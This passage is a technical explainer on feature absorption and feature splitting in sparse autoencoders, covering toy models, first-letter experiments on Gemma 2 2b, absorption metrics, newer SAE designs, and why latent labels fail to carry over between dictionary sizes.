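A latent that fires on one word is usually easy to label, but it can make a more general latent harder to label. Suppose an SAE has one latent for birds and another for owls. The bird latent may fire on sparrows, gulls and most other birds but not on owls, because the owl latent already adds the "bird" direction to the reconstruction there. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues described this pattern in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and named it feature absorption.

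Absorption can occur when one concept, the child, is present only where a more general concept, its parent, is also present. For example, "owl" is a child of "bird", and the word "short" is a child of "starts with S". If an SAE's latents matched these concepts, both the parent's latent and the child's latent would fire on the child. With absorption, only the child's latent fires, and its decoder direction includes the parent's direction as well as its own.

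### Why a gap lowers the loss

Suppose the parent and child features have perpendicular directions g_p and g_c, both of length one, and each feature has strength 1 when present. An input with both features has the activation g_p + g_c. Decoder directions must also have length one, so a child latent that includes the parent has the direction (g_p + g_c)/√2 and must fire at √2, or about 1.41, to reconstruct that activation.

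| | Separate latents | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent's decoder direction | g_p | g_p |
| Child latent's decoder direction | g_c | (g_p + g_c)/√2 |
| Activations when only the parent is present | parent 1, child 0 | parent 1, child 0 |
| Activations when both are present | parent 1, child 1 | parent 0, child 1.41 |
| Sum of activations when both are present | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

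A single "blue square" latent gives the same saving, but it adds a latent to the dictionary, because the SAE still needs one for squares of other colours. A child feature, however, never occurs without its parent, so the SAE never has to reconstruct it alone. The merged direction can therefore replace the child's own direction without adding a latent.

Absorption reduces the average sum of activations more when the child occurs more often. If the parent is present alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on another 5%, absorption lowers the sum from 0.30 to 0.27. The reconstruction is exact in both cases, so even a very weak sparsity penalty favours absorption.

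Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this result by moving the parent's direction into the child latent gradually. A number δ, between 0 and 1, says how much of it has moved. The parent latent's encoder is g_p − δg_c and the child latent's decoder is g_c + δg_p, while the parent's decoder and the child's encoder stay as they were. The reconstruction is exact for every δ, and the average penalty from the two latents is

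p(both) × (2 − δ) + p(parent only)

The penalty therefore falls steadily as δ rises. The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than one, which exaggerates the saving, since full absorption then costs 1 instead of 1.41. If the direction keeps a length of one, the cost of an input with both features is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This also falls throughout, from 2 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1, so the conclusion holds. Training, which changes an SAE in small steps, can therefore go from separate latents to full absorption without the loss ever rising.

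### A toy model with four features

To test whether training produces this result, Chanin and colleagues generated data from four features with perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. They trained an SAE with four latents and an ordinary sparsity penalty. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one clean latent for each.

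They then made one of the rarer features a child of the common one. The child was still present on 5% of inputs, but only when the parent was present too.

| Latent | When it fires | What it adds to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | parent present without the child | parent |
| Child | child present | parent and child |
| Two independent features | own feature present | own feature |

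The parent latent now missed a fifth of the inputs that contained its feature. Its decoder direction still matched that feature perfectly, so checking only the decoder would not reveal the problem. The latent misses these inputs because its encoder has a negative component along the child feature's direction. For example, if the encoder is g_p − g_c, the signal is 1 when the parent feature appears alone and 1 − 1 = 0 when both features are present.

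The child latent has the reverse pattern, with a clean encoder and a mixed decoder. The features here don't overlap, so this asymmetry comes from the sparsity penalty, not interference. Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers might use the asymmetry to detect absorption, or even recover the hierarchy of features in a language model. They warn, however, that the asymmetry can have other causes.

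In real models, a feature's strength varies from one input to the next. When the researchers varied the parent feature's strength in the toy model, absorption became partial.

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These numbers fit the formula above with δ at about 0.78. When the child is present at full strength, its latent supplies 0.78 of the parent's direction, and the parent latent fires only to supply the rest. If the parent's strength is only 0.75, the child latent already covers it and the parent latent stays off. Whether the parent latent fires on a given child can therefore depend on how strongly the model represents the parent in that case.

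Absorption can also occur without a strict hierarchy. In another version, the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time. The parent latent then fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present. When the child occurred alone, its latent fired at 0.95, which implies that the SAE's reconstruction included about 0.3 of the absent parent feature. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that whether absorption persists when co-occurrence is imperfect depends on the strength of the sparsity penalty.

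Absorption also occurs in SAEs that limit the number of active latents instead of penalising the sum of activations. Chanin and colleagues trained one on 12 features, allowing an average of two active latents per input. Their stated feature frequencies imply an average of 2.14 features per input, slightly more than the SAE can represent with a separate latent for each. With absorption, it needs an average of only 1.90 active latents, which is within the limit. The trained SAE showed a clear absorption pattern.

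### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a language model using the first letter of a word, because they could check it without relying on anyone's judgement. Their prompts gave the model a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then a new word whose first letter it had to give. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations at the new word, using 80% of the words for training and the other 20% for testing.

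Most of their tests used Gemma 2 2b and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. In one SAE at layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appeared to represent "starts with S" and detected such words with an F1 of 0.81. But it did not activate on the token "short", though the probe classified that token correctly and the model could name its first letter.

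Latent 1085 fires on "short" instead, along with variants such as "SHORT". Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on the words it detects. A latent's contribution along the probe direction is its activation multiplied by this similarity, so the two latents add about the same amount of "starts with S".

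The "short" latent points towards S far more than chance would explain. Their similarity is only 0.12, but two random directions in this layer's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, positive or negative.

The researchers next checked whether the model uses this component. They measured the model's preference for the right answer as the score of the correct letter minus the average score of the other 25, then zeroed one latent at a time on the word "short". Zeroing latent 1085 changed this preference by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent changed it by well below 0.5.

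Latent 1085 presumably also carries information about the meaning of "short", which might have produced the effect. To test this, the researchers removed the probe direction p from the latent's decoder direction d:

d′ = d − (d · p)p

When they repeated the ablation, the latent no longer had a significant effect. So the latent had affected the model's answer mainly through its small "starts with S" component. This is strong evidence for one word on a task that asks directly about spelling, but it doesn't show how much the model uses a word's first letter in ordinary text.

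In another experiment, the researchers tried to change which letter the model named by switching off the latent for the true first letter and switching on the latent for another. With the best SAEs at layers 7 to 9, the edit had a substantial effect on average, but it worked completely on some words and not at all on others. Absorption may explain some of these failures, because switching off a general latent does nothing on a word where that latent was already off.

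### Counting absorbed cases

Chanin and colleagues measured how common such cases are with an absorption rate. They calculated it for each letter as follows.

1. They chose the SAE's main latents for the letter. They started with the best one and added another whenever it raised the F1 of a probe on those latents by more than 0.03. An SAE may have separate latents for capital and lower-case "L", for instance, and this step prevents such a split from counting as absorption.
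2. They found the words that the ordinary probe classified correctly but on which every main latent was off. If there were more than 200, they used a random sample of 200.
3. They estimated the effect of removing each latent on the model's answer for these words.
4. They counted a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect met two conditions. It needed a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect had to be at least 1.0 larger than that of any other latent.

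The rate is then

absorption rate = absorbed words / words that the probe classifies correctly

Suppose the probe is right about 1,000 words that start with S, the main latents don't activate on 150 of them, and 60 of those 150 meet both conditions in the last step. The absorption rate is then 6%, although the main latents miss 15% of the words. The other 90 misses could be absorption that the test doesn't detect, or the main latents could just be bad at identifying these words.

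The researchers chose these thresholds by inspecting examples. They expect any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0 to work equally well, which is plausible because the effect for "short" was so large. The similarity threshold of 0.025 is lenient, since roughly one random direction in nine would pass it. The ablation is the main test, and they use the similarity threshold mainly to avoid running ablations on obviously unrelated latents.

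The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Rates were higher in wider and sparser SAEs. Both trends make sense, because a wider SAE has more room for specific latents, such as one for "short", that can absorb a general one, and a lower L0 puts more pressure on the SAE to activate fewer latents. The researchers saw no obvious trend across layers, and the rate for each letter varied widely between SAEs. They also found absorption in a smaller number of SAEs they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

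No choice of L0 made the first-letter latents as good as the probes. Latents in SAEs with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall for their letter, while those in SAEs with a high L0 tended to have the reverse. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2b and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also varied by letter, with rare letters such as Z doing best at the lowest L0.

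The absorption rate applies only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2b. At about layer 18, the model copies the first letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where it produces the answer. After that, removing a latent at the word has little effect, whether or not that latent has absorbed the letter. Chanin and colleagues believe absorption continues in the later layers, but this method can't confirm it.

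They also consider their rate an underestimate in the layers where it does apply. It excludes cases where several latents share the absorbed direction, because no single latent then has a dominant effect. It also excludes partial absorption, because the main latent must be completely off for a case to count. The test counts each word in the vocabulary once, but absorbing a frequent word increases sparsity more than absorbing a rare one, so the share of missed words in running text may be higher still.

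Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, revised the measure to include shared and partial absorption. They replaced the ablation with a calculation of how much each latent adds along the probe direction. Let M be the total from the main latents and A the total from other latents that point the same way. If the main latents don't account for all of the letter's presence in the model's activation, the word's score is

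absorption score = A / (A + M)

For example, if the main latents add 6 and other latents add 2, the score is 0.25. If the main latents account for the whole total, the score is 0. The final score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly.

This version works at every layer, but it no longer checks whether the model uses the absorbed direction. The published settings also set no minimum for a latent's similarity to the probe or for its contribution, so any active latent that points even slightly in the probe's direction counts. With dozens of latents active at once, a few will do so by chance, so the revised score is probably above zero even for an SAE with no absorption. The score is more useful for comparing SAEs than for estimating how much absorption a single SAE has.

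Using this score, Karvonen and colleagues confirmed the earlier trends. In their comparison of seven designs, absorption fell as L0 rose. Chance contributions can't explain this trend, because a higher L0 means more active latents that might happen to point towards the letter, which should raise the score. As they increased the dictionary from about 4,000 latents to about 65,000, absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Automated label scores generally improved over the same range, which Karvonen and colleagues take to mean that larger dictionaries have more interpretable latents. But these scores are a poor check for absorption, because the tests seldom include the words on which a general latent fails.

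### What each label leaves out

The label "starts with S" is too broad for latent 6510 because it includes "short" and other words that don't activate the latent. These words lower the label's precision, though its recall may be high. An explainer given only activating passages can't detect the problem, because every marked word in them starts with S.

The label "the word 'short'" is incomplete for latent 1085 because it omits the "starts with S" direction that absorption adds to the latent's decoder. Tests of where the latent fires cannot reveal this omission. Absorption does not add the direction to the encoder, so the label may still predict firing perfectly. Someone who strengthens this latent to make a model write about short things would also strengthen the "starts with S" direction.

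The two omissions can mislead the same researcher. Suppose the researcher wants to remove information about first letters and switches off every latent whose label mentions a first letter. The model would still have that information for the word "short", through a latent whose label mentions only the word.

Chanin and colleagues raise the same concern about detecting bias or deceptive behaviour, where users need a latent to fire on every case. A latent labelled "deception" might fire on most deceptive text but stay off on one common kind because a more specific latent has absorbed it. Examples of the latent firing would all support the label, so they wouldn't reveal the missed cases. Where labelled examples of the concept exist, a linear probe is likely to be a safer detector than a latent, as it was for every SAE in the first-letter tests.

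These gaps are a failure of the SAE, which has no latent that fires wherever the concept is present. The concept has a simple name, the probe detects it in the model's activation, and the model can use it to answer. The cause is less clear for many polysemantic latents, where the fault may lie with the dictionary or with people's lack of a concept.

### "Starts with S, except ..."

Adding the exceptions to the label works well for a latent with one gap. "Words that start with S, except 'short'" is clear and easy to test. For a latent with many gaps, the label becomes a list, because the exceptions share no pattern that would help predict the next one. They depend on which S words have their own latents in that SAE and which of those latents have absorbed the "starts with S" feature. Someone who knew that a latent fails on "short", "system" and "seven" would have no reason to expect it to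 fail on "silver".

The list would also be valid for only one SAE, since a wider or sparser dictionary trained on the same model would probably have other exceptions. Even within one SAE, partial absorption could make "short" an exception in some passages but not others, depending on how strongly the model represents the first letter there. The toy model suggests this can happen, though Chanin and colleagues didn't test how often it does in real text.

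Finding the exceptions is also difficult because it requires an independent way of knowing where the concept is present, such as a probe trained on labelled examples. A short program can label the whole vocabulary by first letter, but people would have to label many passages for sarcasm or deception. Anyone who had done that work might prefer the resulting probe to the latent.

The label "Starts with S, except ..." therefore records known failures, but a reader can't use it to predict what the latent will do on a word nobody has checked. A more useful label might keep the plain concept and add an estimate of how often the latent fires when the concept is present. It could also name any known absorbing latents. To detect S words, a user could then check whether latent 6510 or latent 1085 was active, which would at least cover "short".

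### Can different training close the gaps?

Tying each latent's encoder and decoder, so that both use the same direction, seemed to prevent absorption in early toy models. It should work because the parent latent's encoder can't subtract the child's direction unless its decoder also subtracts it from the reconstruction. But *Broken Latents*, a follow-up by the same researchers, reports that tied SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2b still appeared to have absorption or something similar. Tying also failed in toy models when the SAE had fewer latents than there were features, which is probably the usual situation for a language model.

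*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced the Matryoshka SAE, whose nested dictionaries discourage absorption. Suppose "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and "short" is only in a larger one. On the word "short", the small dictionary can't use the "short" latent, so leaving the general latent off would double its squared error, from 1 to 2 in the earlier calculation. The design doesn't provide this protection if both latents first appear in the same dictionary.

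In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption of the seven designs, particularly at the usual L0 of 40 to 200. The researchers reported a 30 to 40% advantage for such hierarchical designs on absorption and one related measure. Reconstruction was slightly worse, and above an L0 of 200 the Matryoshka design was often no longer the best across the benchmark. Martin-Linares and Ling add that the extra reconstructions make training use more compute, and that repeating the training is not guaranteed to produce the same general latents. The small inner dictionaries are also more prone to feature hedging.

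*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) enforces the hierarchy directly. Each latent above the lowest layer of the tree can have a parent latent, and it can fire only when that parent does. If the parent of a "short" latent is a "starts with S" latent, the SAE can't use the specific latent on "short" while leaving the general one off. The loss also requires each layer of the tree, together with the layers below it, to reconstruct the activation. During training, latents that have stopped firing are periodically moved to parents that need more children.

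A tree gives each latent only one parent, but "short" belongs under "starts with S", "adjectives" and "words about size". If the SAE assigns it to "adjectives", the rule doesn't stop the "short" latent from absorbing "starts with S". In a deeper tree, "short" could have several ancestors, but they would have to form a single chain in which each concept implies the one above it, and these three don't imply one another.

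Cao and colleagues compared SAEs with about 24,000 latents on GPT-2 small, at L0s from 32 to 80. Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and less than ordinary top-k SAEs. They also reconstructed activations better than either. With about 6,000 latents, Tree SAEs had less absorption than Matryoshka SAEs, but the two were roughly equal with about 49,000.

The main drawback was that more latents were dead, meaning they never fired. A latent assigned to an unsuitable parent may have no opportunity to fire. In one test, 8% of the latents in one layer of the tree were dead without the reassignment step, compared with almost none with it. Cao and colleagues still list dead latents as a limitation. Their main experiments used a milder safeguard against them than this test did, to improve reconstruction.

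Latents can also fire together without sharing a meaning. In one of their Tree SAEs, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" also fired weakly whenever another latent fired on "Republican" and "Democrat". If the rule encourages such activations, a general latent might have fewer gaps but fire on unrelated text. Its label would then have lower recall instead of lower precision.

*C²R* (2026) keeps the usual structure and adds a term to the training loss that encourages consistency across samples. It reports the lowest absorption of the methods it compares on both Gemma 2 2b and a model with about 8 billion parameters, while preserving reconstruction quality.

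*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) addresses features that need more than one direction. The months of the year, for example, form a ring in the activations of the language model Mistral 7B, and an ordinary SAE uses many latents to cover different parts of it. A subspace-aware SAE, or SASA, replaces single latents with small groups of directions and limits the number of active groups. Using a second direction within an active group doesn't count against this limit. If "weekday" and "Monday" share a group, leaving one of them out no longer reduces the number of active groups.

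SASA was compared on GPT-2 small with three designs that give each latent a single direction: top-k, batch top-k (which applies the limit on average across a batch) and Matryoshka. All the SAEs had 24,576 decoder directions and a target L0 of 120. SASA arranged its directions in 4,096 groups of six, with 20 groups active on each token.

| Measure | SASA | Best of the other three designs |
|---|---|---|
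| First-letter cases with all main latents off and another latent carrying the letter | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Average absorption for ten families of concepts, such as weekdays and countries | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in identifying the member of a family from the active directions | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Model performance recovered when the reconstruction replaces the activation | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Automated label score | 83.2% | 88.4% |

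The first-letter result is more convincing evidence of reduced absorption, because Dalili and Mahdavi scored individual directions for every design in that test. For the concept families, they scored each SASA group as a single unit, so "weekday" and "Monday" could share a group without counting as absorption. When they reduced the groups from six directions to two, absorption for the families rose to 43.4%, close to the best of the other designs, while average first-letter absorption rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%.

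SASA also did better on Mistral 7B, where all main latents were off in 4.4% of first-letter cases, compared with 17.0% for the ordinary SAE. This comparison is less controlled because the ordinary SAE came from earlier work and was trained differently.

The GPT-2 comparison also casts some doubt on the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs, because the Matryoshka SAE did no better than the batch top-k SAE, which had the 21.4% in the first row. Cao and colleagues found much less absorption in Matryoshka SAEs than in top-k ones on the same language model. The two studies used different layers, training texts and L0s, any of which could explain the disagreement, so a ranking of designs from one set of SAEs may not apply to another.

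SASA's reconstruction looks only slightly worse, but it lost 1.3% of the model's performance, compared with 0.3% for batch top-k. Its label score was also lower than those of the other three designs, which ranged from 86.3% to 88.4%. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a group's activity may be harder to describe because the group combines several related values. One of their GPT-2 groups responds to days, months, years and seasons, with each kind in its own region of the group's six-dimensional space. The label "units of time" describes when the group is active but omits which kind of unit is present, information that the group's directions contain.

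## How the right label changes with dictionary size

Absorption leaves a general latent in place, but the latent fails to fire on some inputs that its label covers. In feature splitting, several more specific latents in a larger SAE may replace the general one entirely. A label that was accurate in one SAE may therefore match no single latent in another.

Bricken and colleagues found more base64 latents in larger dictionaries. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one, which seemed to fire on every token of base64 text. Their dictionary of 4,096 had three, for letters, digits and encoded text, which together covered roughly the same tokens. A dictionary of 16,384 had many more. "Base64-encoded text" is therefore a good label for the latent in the smallest dictionary but too broad for any of the three in the next.

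By splitting letters from digits, the larger dictionary separates cases in which the model makes different predictions. The digit latent supports digits as the next token much less than the letter latent does. Bricken and colleagues think this is because the tokenizer normally combines two digits in a row into a single token, so a token that consists of one digit rarely comes before another digit.

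Splitting may also explain some latents that look too simple. In small dictionaries, the same researchers found many latents that each seemed to fire on every instance of one token, such as "P" at the start of a word. This puzzled them, because the model can learn which tokens usually follow "P" without its MLP layer. In larger dictionaries, they found many latents for "P", each with its own context and effect on the output. The label "P at the start of a word" accurately described the small dictionary's latent, but that latent was probably a blend of many features that the model represents separately.

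### Detecting a split

A split can also show up within a single SAE. In one SAE for the first layer of Gemma 2 2b, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105, Chanin and colleagues found that latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and latent 7657 on tokens that start with a capital "L". They started from the concept "starts with L" and asked how many latents it takes to detect it, so they could call this a split without comparing the SAE to a smaller one.

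Their method, k-sparse probing, builds a classifier from only k latents. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on all the latents, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero. They then kept the k latents with the largest weights and trained a new probe on those alone, for every k from 1 to 15. They counted a latent as part of a split if adding it raised the probe's F1 by more than 0.03. Adding a second latent raised F1 sharply for "L" but hardly changed it for "N".

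They chose a threshold of 0.03 after inspecting cases like this one, in which a split raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. One would expect a rise of that size if the second latent covers a modest share of the words. Suppose one latent fires on 90% of the words that start with L and on nothing else. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.9, so its F1 is 2 × 0.9 / 1.9 = 0.947. A second latent for the other 10% would bring F1 to 1, a rise of 0.053. By the same arithmetic, the second latent has to cover about 6% of the words to reach the threshold.

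The rule works less well when a concept breaks into many small pieces. If n latents each cover an equal share of a concept, with no false alarms, a probe on k of them has an F1 of

2k / (n + k)

With 100 such latents, F1 is 0.020 for one latent and 0.039 for two. Each further latent adds less than 0.03, so the rule would detect no split. However, the first latent's very low F1 would show that something was wrong.

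Splits were more common in SAEs with a lower L0. This makes sense if the model represents the first letter and the capital as separate features, because a single latent for capital "L" then lets the SAE activate one latent instead of two, just as a "blue square" latent can replace separate latents for "blue" and "square". A label can therefore become inaccurate when researchers retrain an SAE at the same width but with stricter sparsity.

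### One label before and after

An invented example illustrates the problem with keeping an old label. A sample of text has 1,000 tokens that start with L, 600 lower-case and 400 capitalized. A small SAE has one latent for these tokens, and a larger SAE has two.

| Latent | Fires on lower-case "l" | Fires on capital "L" | Fires on other tokens | Recall of "starts with L" | Precision of "starts with L" |
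|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small SAE, general | 570 | 380 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Larger SAE, lower-case | 570 | 0 | 30 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Larger SAE, capital | 0 | 380 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.38 |

The label loses only precision. Its recall is the same in every row because 95% of what each latent fires on starts with L. As with "starts with S", activating passages alone don't reveal the loss, so an explainer may well give both new latents the old label. This is especially likely for the lower-case latent, since most text is in lower case and there is no particular reason to mention it.

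In this example, adding one word to the label makes it fit each new latent. "Starts with a lower-case l" has a precision of 570/600 = 0.95 for the first, and "starts with a capital L" has a precision of 380/400 = 0.95 for the second. If every split worked like this, researchers could label a small SAE carefully and then add an adjective to each label whenever they trained a larger one.

### SAE stitching

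That plan would work only if every latent in the larger SAE were a narrower version of exactly one latent in the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues tested this with SAE stitching, in which they move latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. If adding a latent lowers the error, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If adding it raises the error, the smaller SAE probably already had the same information. They call this a reconstruction latent and use it to replace the similar latents in the smaller SAE.

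Testing every combination would take far too much computation, so they used a shortcut. For each latent in the larger SAE, they found the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any in the smaller SAE. Latents below a threshold counted as novel and the rest as reconstruction latents. The threshold was 0.7 for eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs with widths of 16,384 and 32,768.

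Even one doubling of the width produced many new latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest, so they had no earlier label to refine. One of them fires on "make sure", and its nearest directions in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's squared error is 3.29 on text that activates this latent and 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error rises by only half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52.

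The researchers could move in steps from the SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping groups of reconstruction latents. Both changes lowered the error on average. The additions raised L0, while the swaps tended to lower it, which suggests that the larger SAEs represent much of the same information with fewer latents active at a time.

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE. This is the biggest problem for the plan of adding adjectives to old labels, because such a latent has several old labels to choose from. Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar when they traced latents for technical writing through three dictionary sizes. They described the pattern as more complex than a tree, since latents at one size could both split and merge to form those at the next.

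The choice of cosine threshold affects how many latents count as novel and how many as reconstruction latents. A latent that combines two perpendicular directions equally, like the "blue square" latent, has a similarity of 0.71 with each, so at a threshold of 0.7 it only just counts as a descendant of both. An equal combination of three such directions has a similarity of 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even though it contains nothing new. At the Gemma threshold of 0.4, equal combinations of up to six directions would still count as reconstruction latents. Leask and colleagues checked their GPT-2 threshold against the effect of adding individual latents, but the exact share of novel latents still deserves little weight.

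### Why labels do not pass down

A latent for "the" in mathematical prose can have two predecessors in a smaller SAE, one for "the" and one for mathematical prose. Bricken and colleagues report that latents for a word in a particular context often come from latents for the word alone or the subject alone. Here, combining the two old labels gives the right label for the new latent, because it fires only when both the word and the subject are present.

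Joining labels fails when the latents' decoder directions combine but their firing conditions don't, as with the Einstein latent and the label "famous German scientists". Stitching compares decoder directions, so the resulting family tree shows what latents add to the reconstruction but little about when they fire.

Sometimes the difference between latents can't be described. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a case in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. At least ten latents share a two-valued fact about position in the sentence. Each fires on a small set of prompts, the sets hardly overlap, and none has an obvious meaning. All ten could take the label for the position, but no known adjective would separate them. The review suggests a causal test of whether they play different roles in the model.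 If they don't, the split may only serve the training objective. The review also mentions an artificial data set on which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents achieves a lower loss than the best dictionary of two.

A split may also leave no latent for the original concept. Martin-Linares and Ling give the example of a "punctuation marks" latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, even though the model may rely on the general category. The old label still describes the new latents as a set, but it is too broad for each one.

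### Matching directions, different labels

Even a latent with one clear counterpart in a larger SAE can need a new label. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. The table shows what happens to the prefix "a" from an SAE with 512 latents to one with 2,048. For each longer prefix, it gives the share of cases on which a latent fires.

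| Latent | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 latents: general "a" latent | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 latents: general "a" latent | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 2,048 latents: "ab" latent | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2,048 latents: "ap" latent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| 2,048 latents: "as" latent | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.78 |

The general latent's decoder direction barely changed. Peng and colleagues express each direction as a sum of directions from their largest SAE, and the direction for "a" has a weight of 0.91 in the sum for the smaller SAE's latent and 0.92 in the sum for the larger SAE's. Judged by direction alone, these would count as the same latent, but the label "begins with a" is much less precise in the larger SAE because the specific latents have absorbed most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" cases.

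Comparing where latents fire is closer to what a label needs, but the usual thresholds are lenient. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, analyse an idealised split in which every new latent keeps the old decoder direction but fires only on its own part of the old latent's inputs. They define activation similarity as the average product of two latents' activations, scaled so that identical latents score 1. For the old latent and new latent i, it comes to

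similarity = √(mᵢ / m)

Here m is the average of the old latent's squared activation, and mᵢ is the part of that average from inputs on which the new latent fires. If all the activations are equally strong, mᵢ/m is the share of the old latent's activating inputs on which the new latent also fires.

In the letter L example, leaving out the stray firings, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so the activation similarities are 0.77 and 0.63. The decoder similarity is 1 for both new latents. Copying labels wherever the decoder similarity is above 0.7 would label both latents "starts with L". Using the same cut-off for activation similarity would give that label only to the lower-case latent, where the label's precision is still poor. An activation similarity of 0.7 corresponds to a share of 0.49, so a label that was perfect for the old latent can be wrong about half the time for a new latent that passes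 the cut-off.

Suvorikova and colleagues also compared SAEs that differ only in their random starting values. They trained the SAEs on a tiny model of children's stories and matched whole dictionaries by dividing each latent's average squared activation among the latents of the other SAE. One latent in each of two SAEs responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". The match assigned 98.75% of the first latent's average squared activation to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second's total. The second latent may fire on more kinds of text, or just more strongly on the same text, so the three shared top words are not enough to decide whether one label fits both.

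### Is there a correct level of detail?

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an idealised set of features that an SAE of unlimited size would find. On this view, the latents of a small dictionary summarise those features, representing roughly the same content less specifically. A label for one of these latents is therefore also a summary, and a more specific label exists.

Peng and colleagues propose a testable theory that assumes each activation is a sum of a few features from one fixed list. Under further conditions on the data and the sparsity, they prove that an SAE too small for the whole list still recovers the most frequent features, and that a larger SAE keeps these and adds rarer ones. If these conditions hold, many labels from a small SAE should remain valid in a larger one. They also extend the proof to features in a hierarchy, where a large enough SAE should have a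 latent that fires on all cases of a general feature, alongside latents for its specific versions.

Their results give the theory some support. In SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for one embedding model and 69.4% for the other had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in all five larger SAEs. When latents were matched by where they fired, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. They also tested latents on letter prefixes, places and biological species. At every level of generality, the best latents were on average most accurate in the two largest SAEs. For the prefix "a", the best general latent got worse as the dictionary grew and then recovered.

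However, the SAEs differed in sparsity as well as size, with 32 latents active on each text in the smaller ones and 128 in the two largest. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, the dip for the prefix "a" disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from overly strict sparsity. Chanin and colleagues likewise found more splits at low L0. On this account, label changes attributed to dictionary size are partly due to changes in sparsity relative to what the model needs.

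Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible features, and their results only partly fit the theory of Peng and colleagues. The novel latents in their larger SAEs fit it well, since a small dictionary should miss the rarer features. The composite latents fit it badly, because Peng and colleagues expect mixtures to split into separate latents as SAEs grow. For example, one latent in an SAE with 4,096 latents fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, and Peng and colleagues' largest SAE has separate latents for these. Leask and colleagues instead found that latents in large SAEs combine those of smaller ones. But they kept L0 between 35 and 44 while the width grew more than a hundredfold. Repeating the stitching experiment with an L0 that rises with width would show whether the composites remain.

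The evidence so far that labels stabilize is encouraging but limited. It comes only from embedding models, but Karvonen and colleagues found more absorption in wider SAEs in a model that generates text. A match at 0.7 is also too loose to show that a label still fits. The theory requires a suitable level of sparsity, which nobody knows in advance for a language model.

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. Chanin and colleagues similarly say that either one latent or a pair may be more useful for "L", depending on the context. The single latent from the dictionary of 512 would be best for finding all the base64 in a body of text, but studying why the model seldom predicts a digit after a digit requires the separate latents. This advice gives no way to choose a width before trying several, and Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their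 methods don't identify the right size for a task.

A label can also be read more narrowly, as a claim about one latent in one SAE. "Starts with L" is then right for the general latent in the small SAE and wrong for the pair in the larger one, and the question of which SAE has the correct label for the model does not arise. Label recall and precision already fit this reading, because they measure a label against a particular latent's firing. The reading is compatible with the existence of an ideal list of features, so it stays usable whether or not Peng and colleagues are right. It does mean that labels can't be copied from one SAE to another without retesting, and that a label needs to include the SAE's width and L0.

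### Many latents with the same label

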